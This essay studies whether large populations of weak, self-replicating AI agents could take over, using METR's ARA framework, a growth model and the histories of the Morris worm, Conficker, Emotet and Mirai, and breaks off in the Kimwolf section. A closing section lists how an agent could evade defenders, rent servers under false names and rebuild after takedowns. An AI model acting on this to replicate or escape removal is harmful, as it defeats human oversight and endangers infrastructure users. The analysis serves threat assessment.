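# Could many weak, self-copying AI agents take over without superintelligence?

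## The claim and the four conditions it depends on

Worries about AI taking control of the world from people usually assume superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task and could out-plan anyone who tried to stop it. In another threat model, the danger comes from a large population of AI agents, programs that use an AI model to pursue a goal over many steps, running commands and using websites as they go. Each agent is weak on its own, but in this scenario they copy themselves, find money and computing power, and outlast attempts to remove them. Together, through number and persistence, they gain the kind of control that would otherwise take a superintelligence.

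A "weak" agent here is worse than the best human professionals at strategy and research, and much worse than the strongest models of its time. It may still be able to write working code and keep up a convincing email exchange. The comparison with the strongest models matters because people trying to remove the agents can use those models. "Takeover" means that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future and people cannot reverse it. A wave of fraud or a week-long outage of hospital computers would be a disaster, but not a takeover.

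One reason to expect numbers to make up for ability is that repeated attempts raise the chance of at least one success. If an agent succeeds at some kind of fraud once in a hundred tries, five hundred independent tries give at least one success with a probability of 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. This calculation applies only if failures do little to set the agents back and one failure doesn't make the next much more likely. But copies of the same model tend to fail in the same places, and an opponent who learns from each failed attempt makes the next one harder. So the claim seems much more plausible for scam emails than for a campaign against a government, and much of the disagreement is about how far the reasoning for easy cases applies to harder ones.

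### Autonomous replication and adaptation

An AI model is a file of learned numbers, called weights. Running the model to produce output is called inference, and engineers measure its speed in tokens (pieces of words) per second. Many companies keep their weights on their own servers and can cut off a customer's access. Open-weight models lack this safeguard because anyone can download and run them. To operate without relying on a company that could cut it off, an agent needs the weights, the surrounding program that lets the model act, and a machine powerful enough for inference.

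An agent that managed all this would be a replicator, meaning that it makes working copies of itself which can make copies in turn. The wider set of abilities is usually called autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), a term from METR, a non-profit formerly called ARC Evals that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes a system as capable of ARA to the extent that it can do four things without help: make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime; turn money or other resources into more computing power; install its own weights and surrounding program on new systems and improve itself; and recognise when a strategy has failed and switch to another.

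The METR team didn't require an agent to be able to steal its own weights or escape its developer, because they wanted a threshold that would still be useful after somebody else had leaked or stolen the model. The list of required abilities also doesn't include gaining control over people or institutions.

In the tests that accompanied the definition, the researchers built four agents on GPT-4 and an early version of Claude and gave them twelve tasks, most of them considerably easier than surviving in the wild. The agents completed only the easiest. One agent was told to obtain a student's university password with a fraudulent email (the student had consented, and humans intercepted the mail). It researched a different person with the same name and based its email on that person's life. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from ARA, but warned that their tests could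 not rule it out for the next generation of models. The definition is still used, though the scores apply only to models from 2023.

Later work has sometimes used METR's proposal to support more than it was designed to. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), which dates the proposal to July 2023, treats self-replication as an essential step by which an AI forms a fleet of agents and escapes human control. That is a fair reading of why the METR team worried. But an AI that has escaped human control is still some way from taking over, and a program with no intelligence at all escaped human control in 1988.

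### The Morris worm

A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer without anyone running it by hand. *A Failure to Learn from the Past* (2003), by the computer scientist Eugene Spafford, traces the name to a 1975 science fiction novel and notes that researchers at Xerox built the first programs called worms in the late 1970s, to do useful work across a network of cooperating machines. On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released the worm that made the word famous.

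The best account of Morris's intentions is *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit opinion upholding his conviction. According to the opinion, he wanted to show how poor computer security was. Journalists have described his motive differently. Edwards (2026), in *The rise of Moltbook*, writes that he was trying to measure the size of the Internet. Morris designed the worm to use little computing time and go unnoticed. Before copying itself onto a machine, it checked for an existing copy, because several copies would slow the machine down and reveal the worm.

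Morris then realized that administrators could protect a machine by making it report falsely that it already had the worm, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that report. He badly underestimated how often the check would happen. Copies piled up, and machines around the country slowed down or crashed. He and a friend at Harvard sent programmers an anonymous message on how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that it arrived too late. The Second Circuit put the cost of dealing with the worm at between $200 and more than $53,000 for each installation.

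Nobody knows how many machines the worm reached. The US General Accounting Office investigated for Congress and traced the famous figure of 6,000 to a guess (GAO 1989). MIT estimated that the worm had infected a tenth of MIT's machines, and somebody applied that share to the whole Internet, which then had about 60,000 computers. A Harvard researcher who asked around over the network thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate, and put the total losses between $100,000 and $10 million. Spafford gives 3,000 to 6,000 machines.

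According to Spafford, a group at Berkeley had worked out interim steps to halt the worm's spread less than twelve hours after the first sightings, though many sites had by then disconnected from the network and could not easily receive them. Repairs for all the flaws followed that evening, and most sites were free of the worm within two days. It had not destroyed files, revealed passwords, or touched classified systems.

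The worm shows that copying needs no intelligence, since it was a fixed set of instructions that could neither plan nor learn. It also shows that a replicator can do damage its author did not intend, in this case because Morris misjudged one number. GAO, citing computer experts, reported that a slightly enhanced version could have erased files, or stayed hidden for weeks while changing data. Morris's intentions helped keep the damage mild, and the defences contributed little.

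Morris apparently had no way to recall his worm or give it new orders. Later criminals solved that problem with the botnet, a network of hijacked devices that act on shared instructions. When defenders close one route, the operators can send out new code. Some botnets, including Conficker and Emotet, have outlived serious efforts to destroy them, and others, such as Mirai and Kimwolf, grew large by infecting cheap household devices. All of them relied on human ingenuity, whereas a replicator capable of ARA would supply its own.

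### Four conditions

For a population of weak agents to take over, four things have to be true of it.

- Persistence: some copies survive people's efforts to remove them.
- Growth: new copies appear faster than people remove old ones.
- Adaptation: when a countermeasure works, the agents find a way round it without human help.
- Conversion: the population turns its presence on machines into control over what people can do, and keeps that control.

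The Morris worm grew very quickly, persisted for about two days, and could not meet the other two conditions. A population can also meet one condition without meeting another. It can persist for years without growing if it is small and nobody looks hard for it, or it can grow fast and then vanish when a single repair closes its only way in.

Growth is the only one of the four conditions with a simple rule. Let b be the average number of new infections that one infected machine causes per day, and let c be the share of infected machines that people clean per day. A machine then stays infected for 1/c days on average and causes b/c new infections in that time. This ratio is the reproduction number, R, which epidemiologists also use for diseases. The infected population grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1. While vulnerable machines remain plentiful, the number of infected machines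 after t days is the starting number times e^((b − c)t), so a growing population doubles every ln 2/(b − c) days.

If b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, ten infected machines cause three new infections a day and defenders clean one, so R is 3. The doubling time is 0.693/0.2, or about 3.5 days, so a hundred infected machines become roughly 40,000 in a month. If defenders raise c to 0.35 and b stays the same, R falls to about 0.86 and the infected population shrinks.

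The population shrinks slowly, however, because the net loss is only 5% a day. It halves about every fourteen days, so 10,000 infected machines would take around six months to dwindle to one. If defenders lose interest during that time, or the agents find a new way in, R can climb back above 1 and the population can regrow from the machines still infected. Adaptation matters here because defenders change b and c by repairing flaws and cleaning machines, and an adaptive population changes them back.

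Morris had in effect built a removal rate into his worm, because it stopped running whenever its host shut down. The Second Circuit notes that this typically happened once every week or two, so restarts alone made c roughly 0.1. The worm passed a thousand machines in about half a day. Reaching that number from one machine takes ten doublings, so the worm must have doubled roughly once an hour. At that speed b exceeded ten new infections per machine per day, so a removal rate of 0.1 made almost no difference. Only the repairs, which reduced b, could stop the worm.

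Growth also stops when vulnerable machines run out. As infection spreads, more attempts hit machines that are already infected, and the effective value of b falls. In the first example, the population levels off when two thirds of the vulnerable machines are infected, provided that a cleaned machine can be infected again. If cleaning a machine also repairs the flaw, the supply of vulnerable machines runs out and the population eventually dies out. Morris's worm could infect only two families of computers running one branch of the UNIX operating system, so much of the Internet was out of its reach, even at its small size in 1988. An agent that carries its own weights also needs machines that are fast enough for inference. METR has estimated how large a population of rogue agents could grow.

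### From presence to control

None of this arithmetic includes a term for power. Influenza persists, spreads every winter and adapts to vaccines, but it has no political power. Persistence, growth and adaptation describe a population's relationship to its hosts. Conversion concerns its relationship to people who can organise, pass laws, switch machines off and build new ones. A population could meet the other three conditions for decades without getting any closer to conversion.

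There is also reason to think the conditions conflict. A copy survives mostly by using few of its host's resources and attracting little attention. Control requires doing things that people notice, such as seizing something they depend on and refusing to return it, and being noticed raises c. In the worked example, raising c from 0.1 to 0.35 turned rapid growth into decline. The 1988 worm was noticed because it overloaded its hosts, and the experts consulted by GAO feared a quieter version that would have lasted longer. This tendency doesn't prove that a takeover is impossible. A population might stay quiet until it was large enough to act all at once, or it might hold something so valuable that people would not dare to remove it. But either approach would require timing, coordination and sound judgement of its opponents, which weak agents are supposed to lack.

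The case on the other side began with Kinniment and colleagues at METR, who asked what a system might accomplish with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies. The copies could spend money to make more copies, and possibly train more advanced successors. They might get better at something catastrophic, such as designing biological weapons. Even "low-tech" crimes such as ransomware (locking up a victim's data for payment), blackmail, and paying humans to break the law could do great harm at sufficient scale.

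These routes do not all support the same conclusion. If the copies train a far more capable successor, weak agents would only have started the takeover, and the claim that it needs no superintelligence may no longer hold. A biological weapon causes destruction, and to gain control with one, the agents would have to make credible threats and win the standoff that followed. Ransomware and hired criminals best fit the original claim, since they need only ordinary skill repeated many times, but their most obvious gain is money. Kinniment and colleagues offered the list to explain why the risk from such a system becomes so hard to bound, which is a weaker claim than that the system would win.

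## Conficker and Emotet: two botnets that survived attempts to remove them

Botnets are the closest existing equivalent of the population of agents in this threat model, and two of the largest survived for different reasons. Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, copied itself onto millions of Windows computers, but its author did very little with them. Emotet, which researchers first noticed in 2014, was run as a business by operators who broke into computers and sold the access to other criminals. Defenders cut both botnets off from the people running them. Conficker kept spreading without anyone controlling it, while Emotet disappeared for ten months until people rebuilt it.

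### How Conficker spread

On 23 October 2008, Microsoft released an urgent patch for a flaw that let an attacker take over a Windows machine across a network without its user doing anything. Conficker arrived four weeks later and exploited that flaw. The security firm Qualys estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009, according to *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history that The Rendon Group wrote for the US Department of Homeland Security.

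SRI International, a non-profit research institute, had sensors on the Internet that recorded break-in attempts. For most of 20 November, the sensors recorded about 3,000 infected computers an hour, nearly all carrying older malicious programs. The number began to climb at six in the evening and reached 115,000 an hour by nine the next morning, a 38-fold rise in fifteen hours. Conficker was therefore doubling at least every three hours. By late December, SRI put the total at 1 to 1.5 million infected machines.

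A second version, released on 29 December, could also spread through USB sticks and by guessing weak passwords on shared folders. People often saved their files to a USB stick, removed the worm from the computer, and then reinfected it by plugging the stick back in. The worm infected computers in the British, French and German armed forces.

Estimates of Conficker's peak size range from about 5 million to 15 million machines. The highest came from an F-Secure researcher, and others thought it too high. The Rendon Group found almost nobody who would go below 5 million, and its own range for late 2009 was 5 to 13 million. On 28 October 2009, eWeek reported a count of more than 7 million Internet addresses, which can differ widely from the number of machines. One machine can appear under many addresses as its provider reassigns them, and a whole office can share one. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*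 (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports 223 million different addresses in the logs for 2009 alone.

### The fight over contact points

A worm's author needs a way to send it new orders. Older botnets contacted a few dozen fixed web addresses, which defenders had learned to block. Each machine infected with Conficker instead generated a new list of 250 random-looking domain names every day and tried to contact them. The author could generate the same list and had to register only one of the names, while defenders had to block all 250 every day. Encryption stopped anyone else who registered a name from taking over the botnet.

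Researchers worked out how the worm generated its lists of domain names, so defenders could compute future lists and register the names first. Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics, the companies that manage domain names, and ICANN, which coordinates those names worldwide and waived its fees, worked together on this and became known as the Conficker Working Group. They pointed the names at "sinkholes", servers that recorded every infected machine that connected but sent it no commands. When the group went public on 12 February 2009, it had already registered every name for the next ten days.

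In late 2008 the security firm FireEye had already used the same method against Srizbi, a botnet that sent spam. FireEye kept the operators out for about two weeks, but then could not afford to continue, and they took the botnet back.

Conficker's author responded within days of the group's announcement by releasing a version that could receive updates without contacting a listed domain. A major rewrite, Conficker C, followed. From 1 April, it would generate 50,000 domain names a day, spread across the national domains of more than 100 countries. The group had less than three weeks to persuade those countries to cooperate, and mostly succeeded.

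The longer list made the author's job harder too. Each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 names each day, so one registered name would reach about 1% of the machines that day. To reach half of them, the author would have needed about 69 names, since 1 − 0.99^69 is roughly 0.5. Some of the group's members suspected the list was a decoy meant to exhaust them. They worried more about another new feature, which let infected machines pass updates directly to one another.

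In March, before the longer list came into use, the group missed two or three names (the Rendon Group gives both numbers), and the author moved nearly a million machines to the new version. Most members were volunteers with full-time jobs, and several later described burnout.

Conficker's author made their last known move on 7 April 2009, releasing an update that spread from machine to machine and installed a spam program and fake antivirus software. According to Asghari and colleagues, the fake product cost $50 to $100 and close to a million people bought it. In 2011 the FBI and foreign police forces arrested several people connected with the $72 million fraud. The update was set to delete itself on 3 May 2009, which suggests that the author had rented the botnet out for a month. The author apparently lost interest after the update expired. Prince (2010), in *Conficker*, quotes F-Secure's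 Mikko Hypponen calling Conficker a "headless botnet".

The Rendon Group interviewed fifteen members of the working group, and all but one considered the effort to prevent a major attack at least a qualified success. They were judging their own work, however, and their historian adds that Conficker's author "did not seem to have tried his or her hardest". Interviewees also thought that a truly determined author would have found an error and exploited it. The episode shows that defenders can keep up with an opponent who gives up after five months, but it is much weaker evidence that they could keep up with one who keeps trying.

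### Six years of cleaning up

Blocking the author's orders did not stop the copying, because an infected machine could infect others without orders. The sinkholes therefore recorded a large population of replicators that nobody was controlling, which is unusual. Asghari and colleagues analysed the logs for 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014.

In most of these countries, Conficker peaked around the end of 2010, about twenty months after its author's last update. No arrest or new fix explains the timing. Countries where the worm had grown faster tended to peak earlier, which suggests that it ran out of vulnerable machines to infect.

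The number of infected machines t weeks after the peak was close to the peak number times e^(−γt), with a median γ of 0.009 per week. In the growth rule, γ is the removal rate minus the infection rate. The number therefore fell by 37% a year, or by half every 77 weeks. At that pace, a million infected machines would take about thirty years to fall to one. Nearly a million were still infected when the study appeared, six years after the repair.

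Several governments and industry bodies had set up centres to speed up the cleanup, usually by having Internet providers contact customers with infected machines. Asghari and colleagues found no evidence that Conficker declined faster in countries with these centres (p = 0.54), though there were only a handful of centres, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Countries' level of technological development and use of unlicensed software together explained 78% of the variation in peak infection levels. Users of unlicensed Windows often turn off automatic updates, which also turns off automatic cleaning.

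In many countries, Conficker infections even declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, the systems the worm infected. So people who still had Conficker were less likely than the average user to replace an old computer. Two North American providers said that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others were reinfected soon after removing the worm.

People would presumably clean machines faster than 37% a year if a botnet were emptying bank accounts or switching off hospitals. Conficker had been neutralised, and some providers may have decided that removing it wasn't worth the expense. But a replicator that did nothing alarming could be neglected for years too, because people would first have to recognise the danger. Asghari and colleagues also found that 15% of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a much more serious botnet of the time, appeared in the Conficker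 logs. Neglected machines are open to later attackers, though most would be too old and slow for an agent that runs its own AI model.

Nearly seven years after Conficker's release, DomainTools reported that more than 700,000 infected addresses were still routinely calling in. More recent evidence comes from particular places. *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026) describes companies that install network monitoring around old industrial Windows systems, often for the first time in years, and discover old, unnoticed infections with common malware.

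Attackers can reuse such leftovers. In 2019, French police seized the servers of Retadup, a worm that spread on USB sticks, and sent the infected machines an order to delete it. This cleaned more than 850,000 devices but missed forgotten sticks and computers without an Internet connection. In 2024 somebody re-registered the worm's old domain names, and infected sticks now make computers download modern malware, according to CNews' *Побежденный семь лет назад червь Retadup снова заражает устройства в России* (2026). The security company Kaspersky blocked about 15,000 infection attempts in the first nine months of 2026. The surviving copies became a serious threat again only because a person thought of a use for them.

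### Emotet's business

Emotet started as a program for stealing from bank accounts. Its operators later switched to breaking into as many computers as possible and charging other criminals to install their own software there. According to Eurojust and Europol's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021), the customers included the groups behind TrickBot, another botnet, and Ryuk, a ransomware program. The customers carried out the thefts and extortion, so Emotet's operators could concentrate on breaking into computers.

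Emotet spread mostly by email. The messages contained or linked to a Word document that looked like an invoice, a shipping notice or, from 2020, information about Covid-19. If the recipient opened it and agreed to run the small program inside, Emotet installed itself and tried to spread to other machines on the same network. Its code changed from one use to the next, so antivirus programs looking for a known pattern could miss it. Several hundred servers around the world managed the infected machines, infected new ones and served the paying customers.

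A worm like Conficker exploits a software flaw, and a patch permanently fixes that flaw on every machine that installs it. Emotet's operators exploited people's willingness to open email attachments, which no patch can fix, but someone had to keep writing new emails that people would believe.

The UK's National Crime Agency traced the group's accounts on one virtual currency platform and found that $10.5 million moved through them in two years. Over the same period, the group spent almost $500,000 on its servers, according to the agency's statement in WiredGov's *NCA in international takedown of notorious malware Emotet*. That is about $21,000 a month. The $10.5 million isn't profit, because the same money can move more than once and the group may have had accounts elsewhere. Still, the servers seem to have cost only a small part of what the group took in.

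The victims lost far more than that. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* puts the worldwide damage at hundreds of millions of dollars, and Dutch prosecutors gave a similar figure, according to Claims Journal (2021). Ukrainian police estimated $2.5 billion, according to ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET*, which cites WIRED. None of these sources explains how the total was calculated, and the totals depend heavily on whether they include damage from the ransomware that customers installed afterwards. Figures for individual cases are easier to trust. In 2017, a school district in North Carolina lost more than $1.4 million and the use of its network for about two weeks. The US cybersecurity agency CISA estimated that cleanup cost state and local governments up to $1 million per incident.

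### The takedown and the return

In January 2021, police from eight countries, including the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Ukraine, took over Emotet's servers. Infected machines regularly downloaded updates from those servers, so the police replaced the update with their own file, which cut off each machine that downloaded it from Emotet's operators. The FBI counted about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected since the previous April. But the file didn't remove other criminals' software, so customers who had used Emotet to get into a machine could still control it.

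Police also arrested two people. On 25 April German police used the same route to remove Emotet from the infected machines, according to HKCERT's *Emotet malware is back and rebuilding its botnet via TrickBot*. They could do this because Emotet's operators had built a way to change the software on every infected machine at once, and the police had taken control of it. The working group held Conficker's contact points for years but could do little except count the machines that connected, because Conficker checked that its orders came from its author.

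Emotet came back on 14 November 2021. Cisco Talos, the research arm of a network equipment company, saw TrickBot's servers instruct infected machines to download a new version of Emotet. In earlier years Emotet had installed TrickBot, which was then its customer. According to Computer Weekly, Kimberly Goody of the security firm Mandiant had warned at the time of the takedown that TrickBot or another partner could be used to bring Emotet back.

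Emotet seems to have returned for commercial reasons. Binary Defense relays an account from the intelligence firm AdvIntel that former members of the Ryuk group persuaded Emotet's old operators to restart it from their existing code. Ransomware groups had been short of reliable access to victims' networks since the takedown, and the Conti group, which had links to Ryuk, wanted a supplier. This is one firm's interpretation of events inside secretive gangs, but it fits what others saw TrickBot doing.

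The new botnet was at first smaller than the old one. It later passed 100,000 machines, according to DecryptedTech's *Emotet's comeback shows no sign of slowing as bot number exceeds 100,000*. That figure isn't directly comparable to the FBI's 1.6 million, which was a total over more than nine months. These reports show that the operators could rebuild Emotet, but they cover only the early part of the comeback, so we can't tell from them how long the rebuilt version lasted.

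The growth rule cannot account for a recovery like this, because under it a population that reaches zero stays there. The police had cut off or cleaned most of Emotet's machines, but the source code, the people who understood it and a cooperating botnet with spare machines all remained. For the same reason, deleting every running copy of a rogue AI agent would not rule out its return if someone still had the weights and a motive to restart it.

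### Could an AI agent do the operators' work?

Automatic copying kept Conficker alive, but people did everything else for both botnets. Conficker stopped adapting in April 2009, the month its author stopped updating it. Emotet found a new business, new lures and a way back because its operators and their customers thought of them. The obvious reply is that an AI agent could take over this part of the work. It would have to do roughly the following:

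- Watch what defenders do and rewrite the code in response. Conficker's author added an encryption technique to the second version less than three months after its inventors had published it.
- Keep finding ways into new machines, whether through flaws in software or through emails that people believe.
- Rent servers under false names, pay for them, and replace them when they disappear.
- Find customers, agree on prices, collect the money and hide where it came from.
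- Decide when to attack, when to keep quiet and whom to leave alone. The first version of Conficker checked for a Ukrainian keyboard, perhaps because its author wanted to avoid breaking local law.
- Start again after a takedown, with help from others if necessary.

Much of this is ordinary skilled work. According to the Rendon Group, other malicious programs had already used Conficker's methods, and its early success came from combining them and from good timing. A weak agent therefore seems able to do the first three tasks, at least some of the time. Researchers have begun testing self-adapting AI worms on laboratory networks. Emotet's accounts suggest that money may not be an obstacle either, although an agent that has to pay for inference would need much more computing power than a botnet's control servers do.

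An agent would also have advantages over the people it replaced. Police can't arrest it, and it has no reason to quit once it has made money. Conficker's author may have stopped because of the publicity. An agent with the same millions of machines and no fear of prison might have kept releasing new versions until the volunteers fighting it were worn out.

The last two tasks are harder. Emotet's recovery depended on other criminals who wanted it back and trusted its operators enough to lend them machines. An agent could perhaps earn that kind of trust, but only through a long record of successful dealings with criminals who might try to cheat it. Choosing the right moment takes judgement that weak agents are assumed to lack.

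Self-copying agents also face a design problem that more skill doesn't remove. If a copy that finds a way round a new defence can send it to all the others, defenders who capture the channel may be able to send something too, as the police did with Emotet. Encryption of the kind Conficker used makes this much harder as long as the key stays secret, but some copy has to hold the key, and defenders will look for it. If the copies share nothing, there is no channel to capture, but each one has to solve every problem for itself, and a copy that is bad at solving problems will often fail where another has already succeeded.

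An agent that managed all of this would match Emotet's operators, who were people of normal intelligence with years of experience, and they achieved only a profitable crime. Their income depended on companies that stayed in business and could afford a ransom, so they had a reason to leave most of society working. This evidence is limited because neither group appears to have tried to gain control over anything larger. Phillip Porras of SRI warned in 2009 that in the worst case Conficker could disrupt whole countries and the Internet itself, but Conficker's author never tried to do this.

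## Mirai and Kimwolf: botnets built from cheap household devices

In October 2016, somebody used Mirai, a botnet of home cameras, video recorders and routers, to attack the Internet itself, which Conficker's author had never done with that worm's millions of computers. People trying to reach Twitter, Netflix or PayPal couldn't. Kimwolf, which appeared in 2025, grew to about 2 million devices, most of them television boxes, and its operators could send about fifty times as much traffic as Mirai's. Each device is too weak to do much by itself, so the two botnets come close to showing what large numbers alone can achieve.

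### How Mirai spread and how researchers counted it

Many manufacturers sold devices with the same factory password on every unit, and many owners never changed it. A device infected with Mirai contacted random Internet addresses and tried a few of 62 common factory logins on any device that answered. If a login worked, the infected device sent the details to the operators' server, and a separate program running on the operators' equipment installed Mirai on the new device.

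*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) gives the fullest account of Mirai. The researchers monitored traffic to 4.7 million Internet addresses that no device was using. Most traffic to such addresses comes from programs trying addresses at random. Mirai's probes were easy to recognise because the program put the destination address in a field that normally holds a random 32-bit number. Other packets would match by chance only about once in 4.3 billion. Among the 370 billion packets recorded over seven months, the researchers found 116.2 billion matches, compared with about 86 expected by chance.

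The probes came from 55.4 million addresses, but providers kept reassigning addresses, as they had with Conficker. The researchers therefore counted how many devices were probing at the start of each hour.

Mirai began on 1 August 2016 with a two-hour scan from a single address at a hosting company. About forty minutes after the scan ended, 834 devices started probing within one minute. The researchers counted 11,000 infected devices after ten minutes and 64,500 after twenty hours. They give the early doubling time as 75 or 76 minutes, which fits even growth from a single device over those twenty hours (about sixteen doublings), but the actual growth was uneven. After the first ten minutes, the number of infected devices doubled roughly every eight hours. The initial burst presumably came from a list of vulnerable devices that the opening scan had found.

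Some older worms had doubled their infections faster than Mirai, Code Red every 37 minutes and Blaster every nine. Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that weak hardware and slow connections may have slowed Mirai's spread. Most of the infected devices sent probes at under 250 bytes per second, while the Slammer worm sent them at 1.5 megabytes per second, about 6,000 times as fast.

### Why the population stopped growing

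Mirai levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September 2016. It peaked briefly at 600,000 at the end of November and had fallen to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

The November peak is the best evidence that Mirai had been running out of devices to infect. On 26 November a new variant began exploiting a flaw in home routers, which gave it new targets, and the number of infected devices rose sharply within days. It then fell, probably because Deutsche Telekom, whose customers had lost service in the outbreak, quickly fixed its routers through automatic updates. Few of the cameras and recorders had automatic updates.

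Restarts also removed infections, because Mirai ran only in a device's temporary memory. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) infected seven devices in a laboratory, and restarting removed Mirai from all of them. When the researchers reconnected the devices to the open Internet, most caught Mirai again within an hour, and a router did so in under two minutes on average. If that were typical, restarts would explain very little of the plateau, because a device that stays infected for three days and clean for half an hour is infected more than 99% of the time.

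Competition between botnets divided the devices further. Mirai's source code became public on 30 September 2016, and Antonakakis and colleagues later identified 33 groups of control servers with no infrastructure in common. Once installed, Mirai shut down rival programs and closed the route it had used to get in, so that others could not use it. Operators also attacked each other, and 47 of the 484 control servers in the study were targets of Mirai attacks. The original botnet, apparently the largest in late September, had given way to newer ones by mid-October.

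Competition between botnets did little to lower the total number of infected devices, because a device that passes from one botnet to another is still infected. But it kept any single operator from controlling all 600,000 devices at the peak. AI agents would face the same problem if they served different operators or pursued different goals, because they would be competing for the same machines.

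The later decline was concentrated in a few networks. Between September and February, the number of infected devices fell by 38,589, or 98.5%, at Telefónica Colombia and by 90% at the Vietnamese provider VNPT. The researchers read this as a sign that some providers had acted against Mirai, though they don't know what the providers did.

Arrests explain much less, because Mirai's population had levelled off five months before police arrested a suspect in the Deutsche Telekom attack. That arrest came on 23 February 2017, five days before the measurements ended, and Mirai's author was not publicly identified until January of that year. By the time of the arrest, anyone could get the code, and people still use it. *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet 'Evooo1Bot' Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) describes a botnet built on Mirai's framework that researchers had just discovered in August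 2026.

### The attack on Dyn

Mirai's operators used it mainly for distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many devices send a target more traffic than it can handle. On 21 September 2016, they flooded Krebs on Security, a news site about cybercrime, with 623 gigabits per second. That was 35 times the average of the 269 attacks on the site since 2012. If all 200,000 to 300,000 infected devices took part, they sent an average of only 2 to 3 megabits per second each.

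A month later, on 21 October, operators of another Mirai botnet attacked Dyn. Dyn ran part of the domain name system, which converts a name such as twitter.com into the numerical address computers use to connect. The flood of traffic disrupted these lookups for Dyn's customers, including Amazon, GitHub, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit and Twitter. Users could be unable to reach a site even when its own servers were working normally.

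Akamai, a company that delivers web traffic, was running a program that posed as an infected device and recorded the operators' orders. It logged 23 commands against Dyn between 11:07 and 16:55 UTC. The first 21 were mostly bursts of about 25 seconds, and the last two ordered floods lasting one hour and five hours. At 22:17, the operators ordered a final ten-hour attack on a group of servers belonging to Dyn and PlayStation. In total, they ordered about sixteen hours of flooding, but we can't tell from this how long any particular site was unreachable. Antonakakis and colleagues did not estimate the cost.

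The operators may not have intended most of this damage. Several of the Dyn addresses they attacked handled lookups for PlayStation, and on the same day they also attacked Xbox Live and companies that host online games. The researchers think the operators were probably targeting gaming and disrupted Dyn's other customers incidentally. The Morris worm also seems to have done far more harm than its author intended. The attack on Dyn affected so many companies because they all relied on it, so the operators needed only enough traffic to overwhelm that one company.

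Mirai's traffic did much less when the operators spread it across many targets. Some of the botnet's 15,194 recorded attacks targeted huge blocks of addresses, and one targeted the entire Internet. The researchers thought these attacks probably had only a modest effect, because the targets far outnumbered the infected devices. The effect of attacks on a whole country is harder to assess. Lonestar Cell, a Liberian telecom company, was the most frequent target, with 616 attacks in a little over three months. Some reports claimed the attacks had badly damaged Liberia's Internet access, but others disputed this.

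### Cutting infected homes off

Mirai fared worse in homes than in the laboratory. Çetin and colleagues worked with a European Internet provider that had several million customers. From November 2017 to April 2018, they randomly divided 123 customers with Mirai infections into three groups. The provider quarantined one group, emailed another, and told the third nothing for two weeks. Quarantined customers could reach only a page explaining how to remove the infection and 41 approved websites, such as webmail and online banking. They could usually end the quarantine by filling in a form about what they had done to remove the infection.

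| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

The researchers counted a customer as still infected if they saw any sign of Mirai from that customer in the following three weeks. By this strict test, quarantine worked better than doing nothing, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.036), though the groups were small. Email made no detectable difference, and only half of the emailed customers who were later interviewed remembered receiving a message. This may help explain why the national cleanup centres had so little visible effect on Conficker.

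In the growth rule, a median of 66 hours gives a removal rate c of about 0.25 per day, and a median of 26 hours gives about 0.64. A botnet with an infection rate b of 0.4 would grow at the first removal rate and shrink at the second. But the infections didn't end at a steady rate. In the group that received no notice, 26% remained after two weeks, compared with the 3% expected at a steady 0.25 per day. Most infections ended quickly, but the minority that lasted is enough for a botnet to persist.

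Restarts account for part of the quick cleanup. Among customers who were not notified, about 37% of infections disappeared within an hour. Business customers, who probably leave their equipment running, stayed infected for a median of 198 hours. In an earlier group of 97 quarantined customers, only five showed signs of Mirai again in the next five months, even though the laboratory devices had been infected within minutes. Çetin and colleagues considered several explanations for this low reinfection rate and found none satisfactory.

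Customers managed this without understanding the problem well. About a third of those in quarantine told the provider they had run antivirus software on their PC, which does nothing for an infected camera. But around 40% said they had disconnected a device, which works even if the owner is wrong about the cause.

Providers have little reason to quarantine customers on a large scale. About half of the quarantined customers called the help desk, some could not work, and a few threatened to cancel their contracts. The provider has to deal with these complaints, while much of the benefit goes to whoever the botnet would have attacked next. Still, more than 87% of the addresses infected with Mirai belonged to consumer broadband networks, so the companies running those networks could disconnect most of the botnet if somebody paid or forced them to. Çetin and colleagues warned that cleanup rates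 would change once attackers found ways for their malware to survive a restart.

### Kimwolf

Kimwolf is harder to remove. Techzine's *Kimwolf botnet affects 2 million Android devices* advises owners to wipe infected TV boxes or destroy them. The people behind Kimwolf started with routers and similar devices in 2024, under the name Aisuru, and moved to Android TV boxes around August 2025, according to *Kimwolf v7* (August 2026) from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

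Many of the boxes are unofficial products, and some come with a maintenance feature that lets anyone on the same home network install software. A home router normally keeps outsiders off that network, but Kimwolf's operators got in through residential proxy services, which charge customers to send traffic through other people's home connections. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the software that turns a device into a proxy is often hidden in mobile apps and games. Some boxes probably contained this software before anyone bought them.

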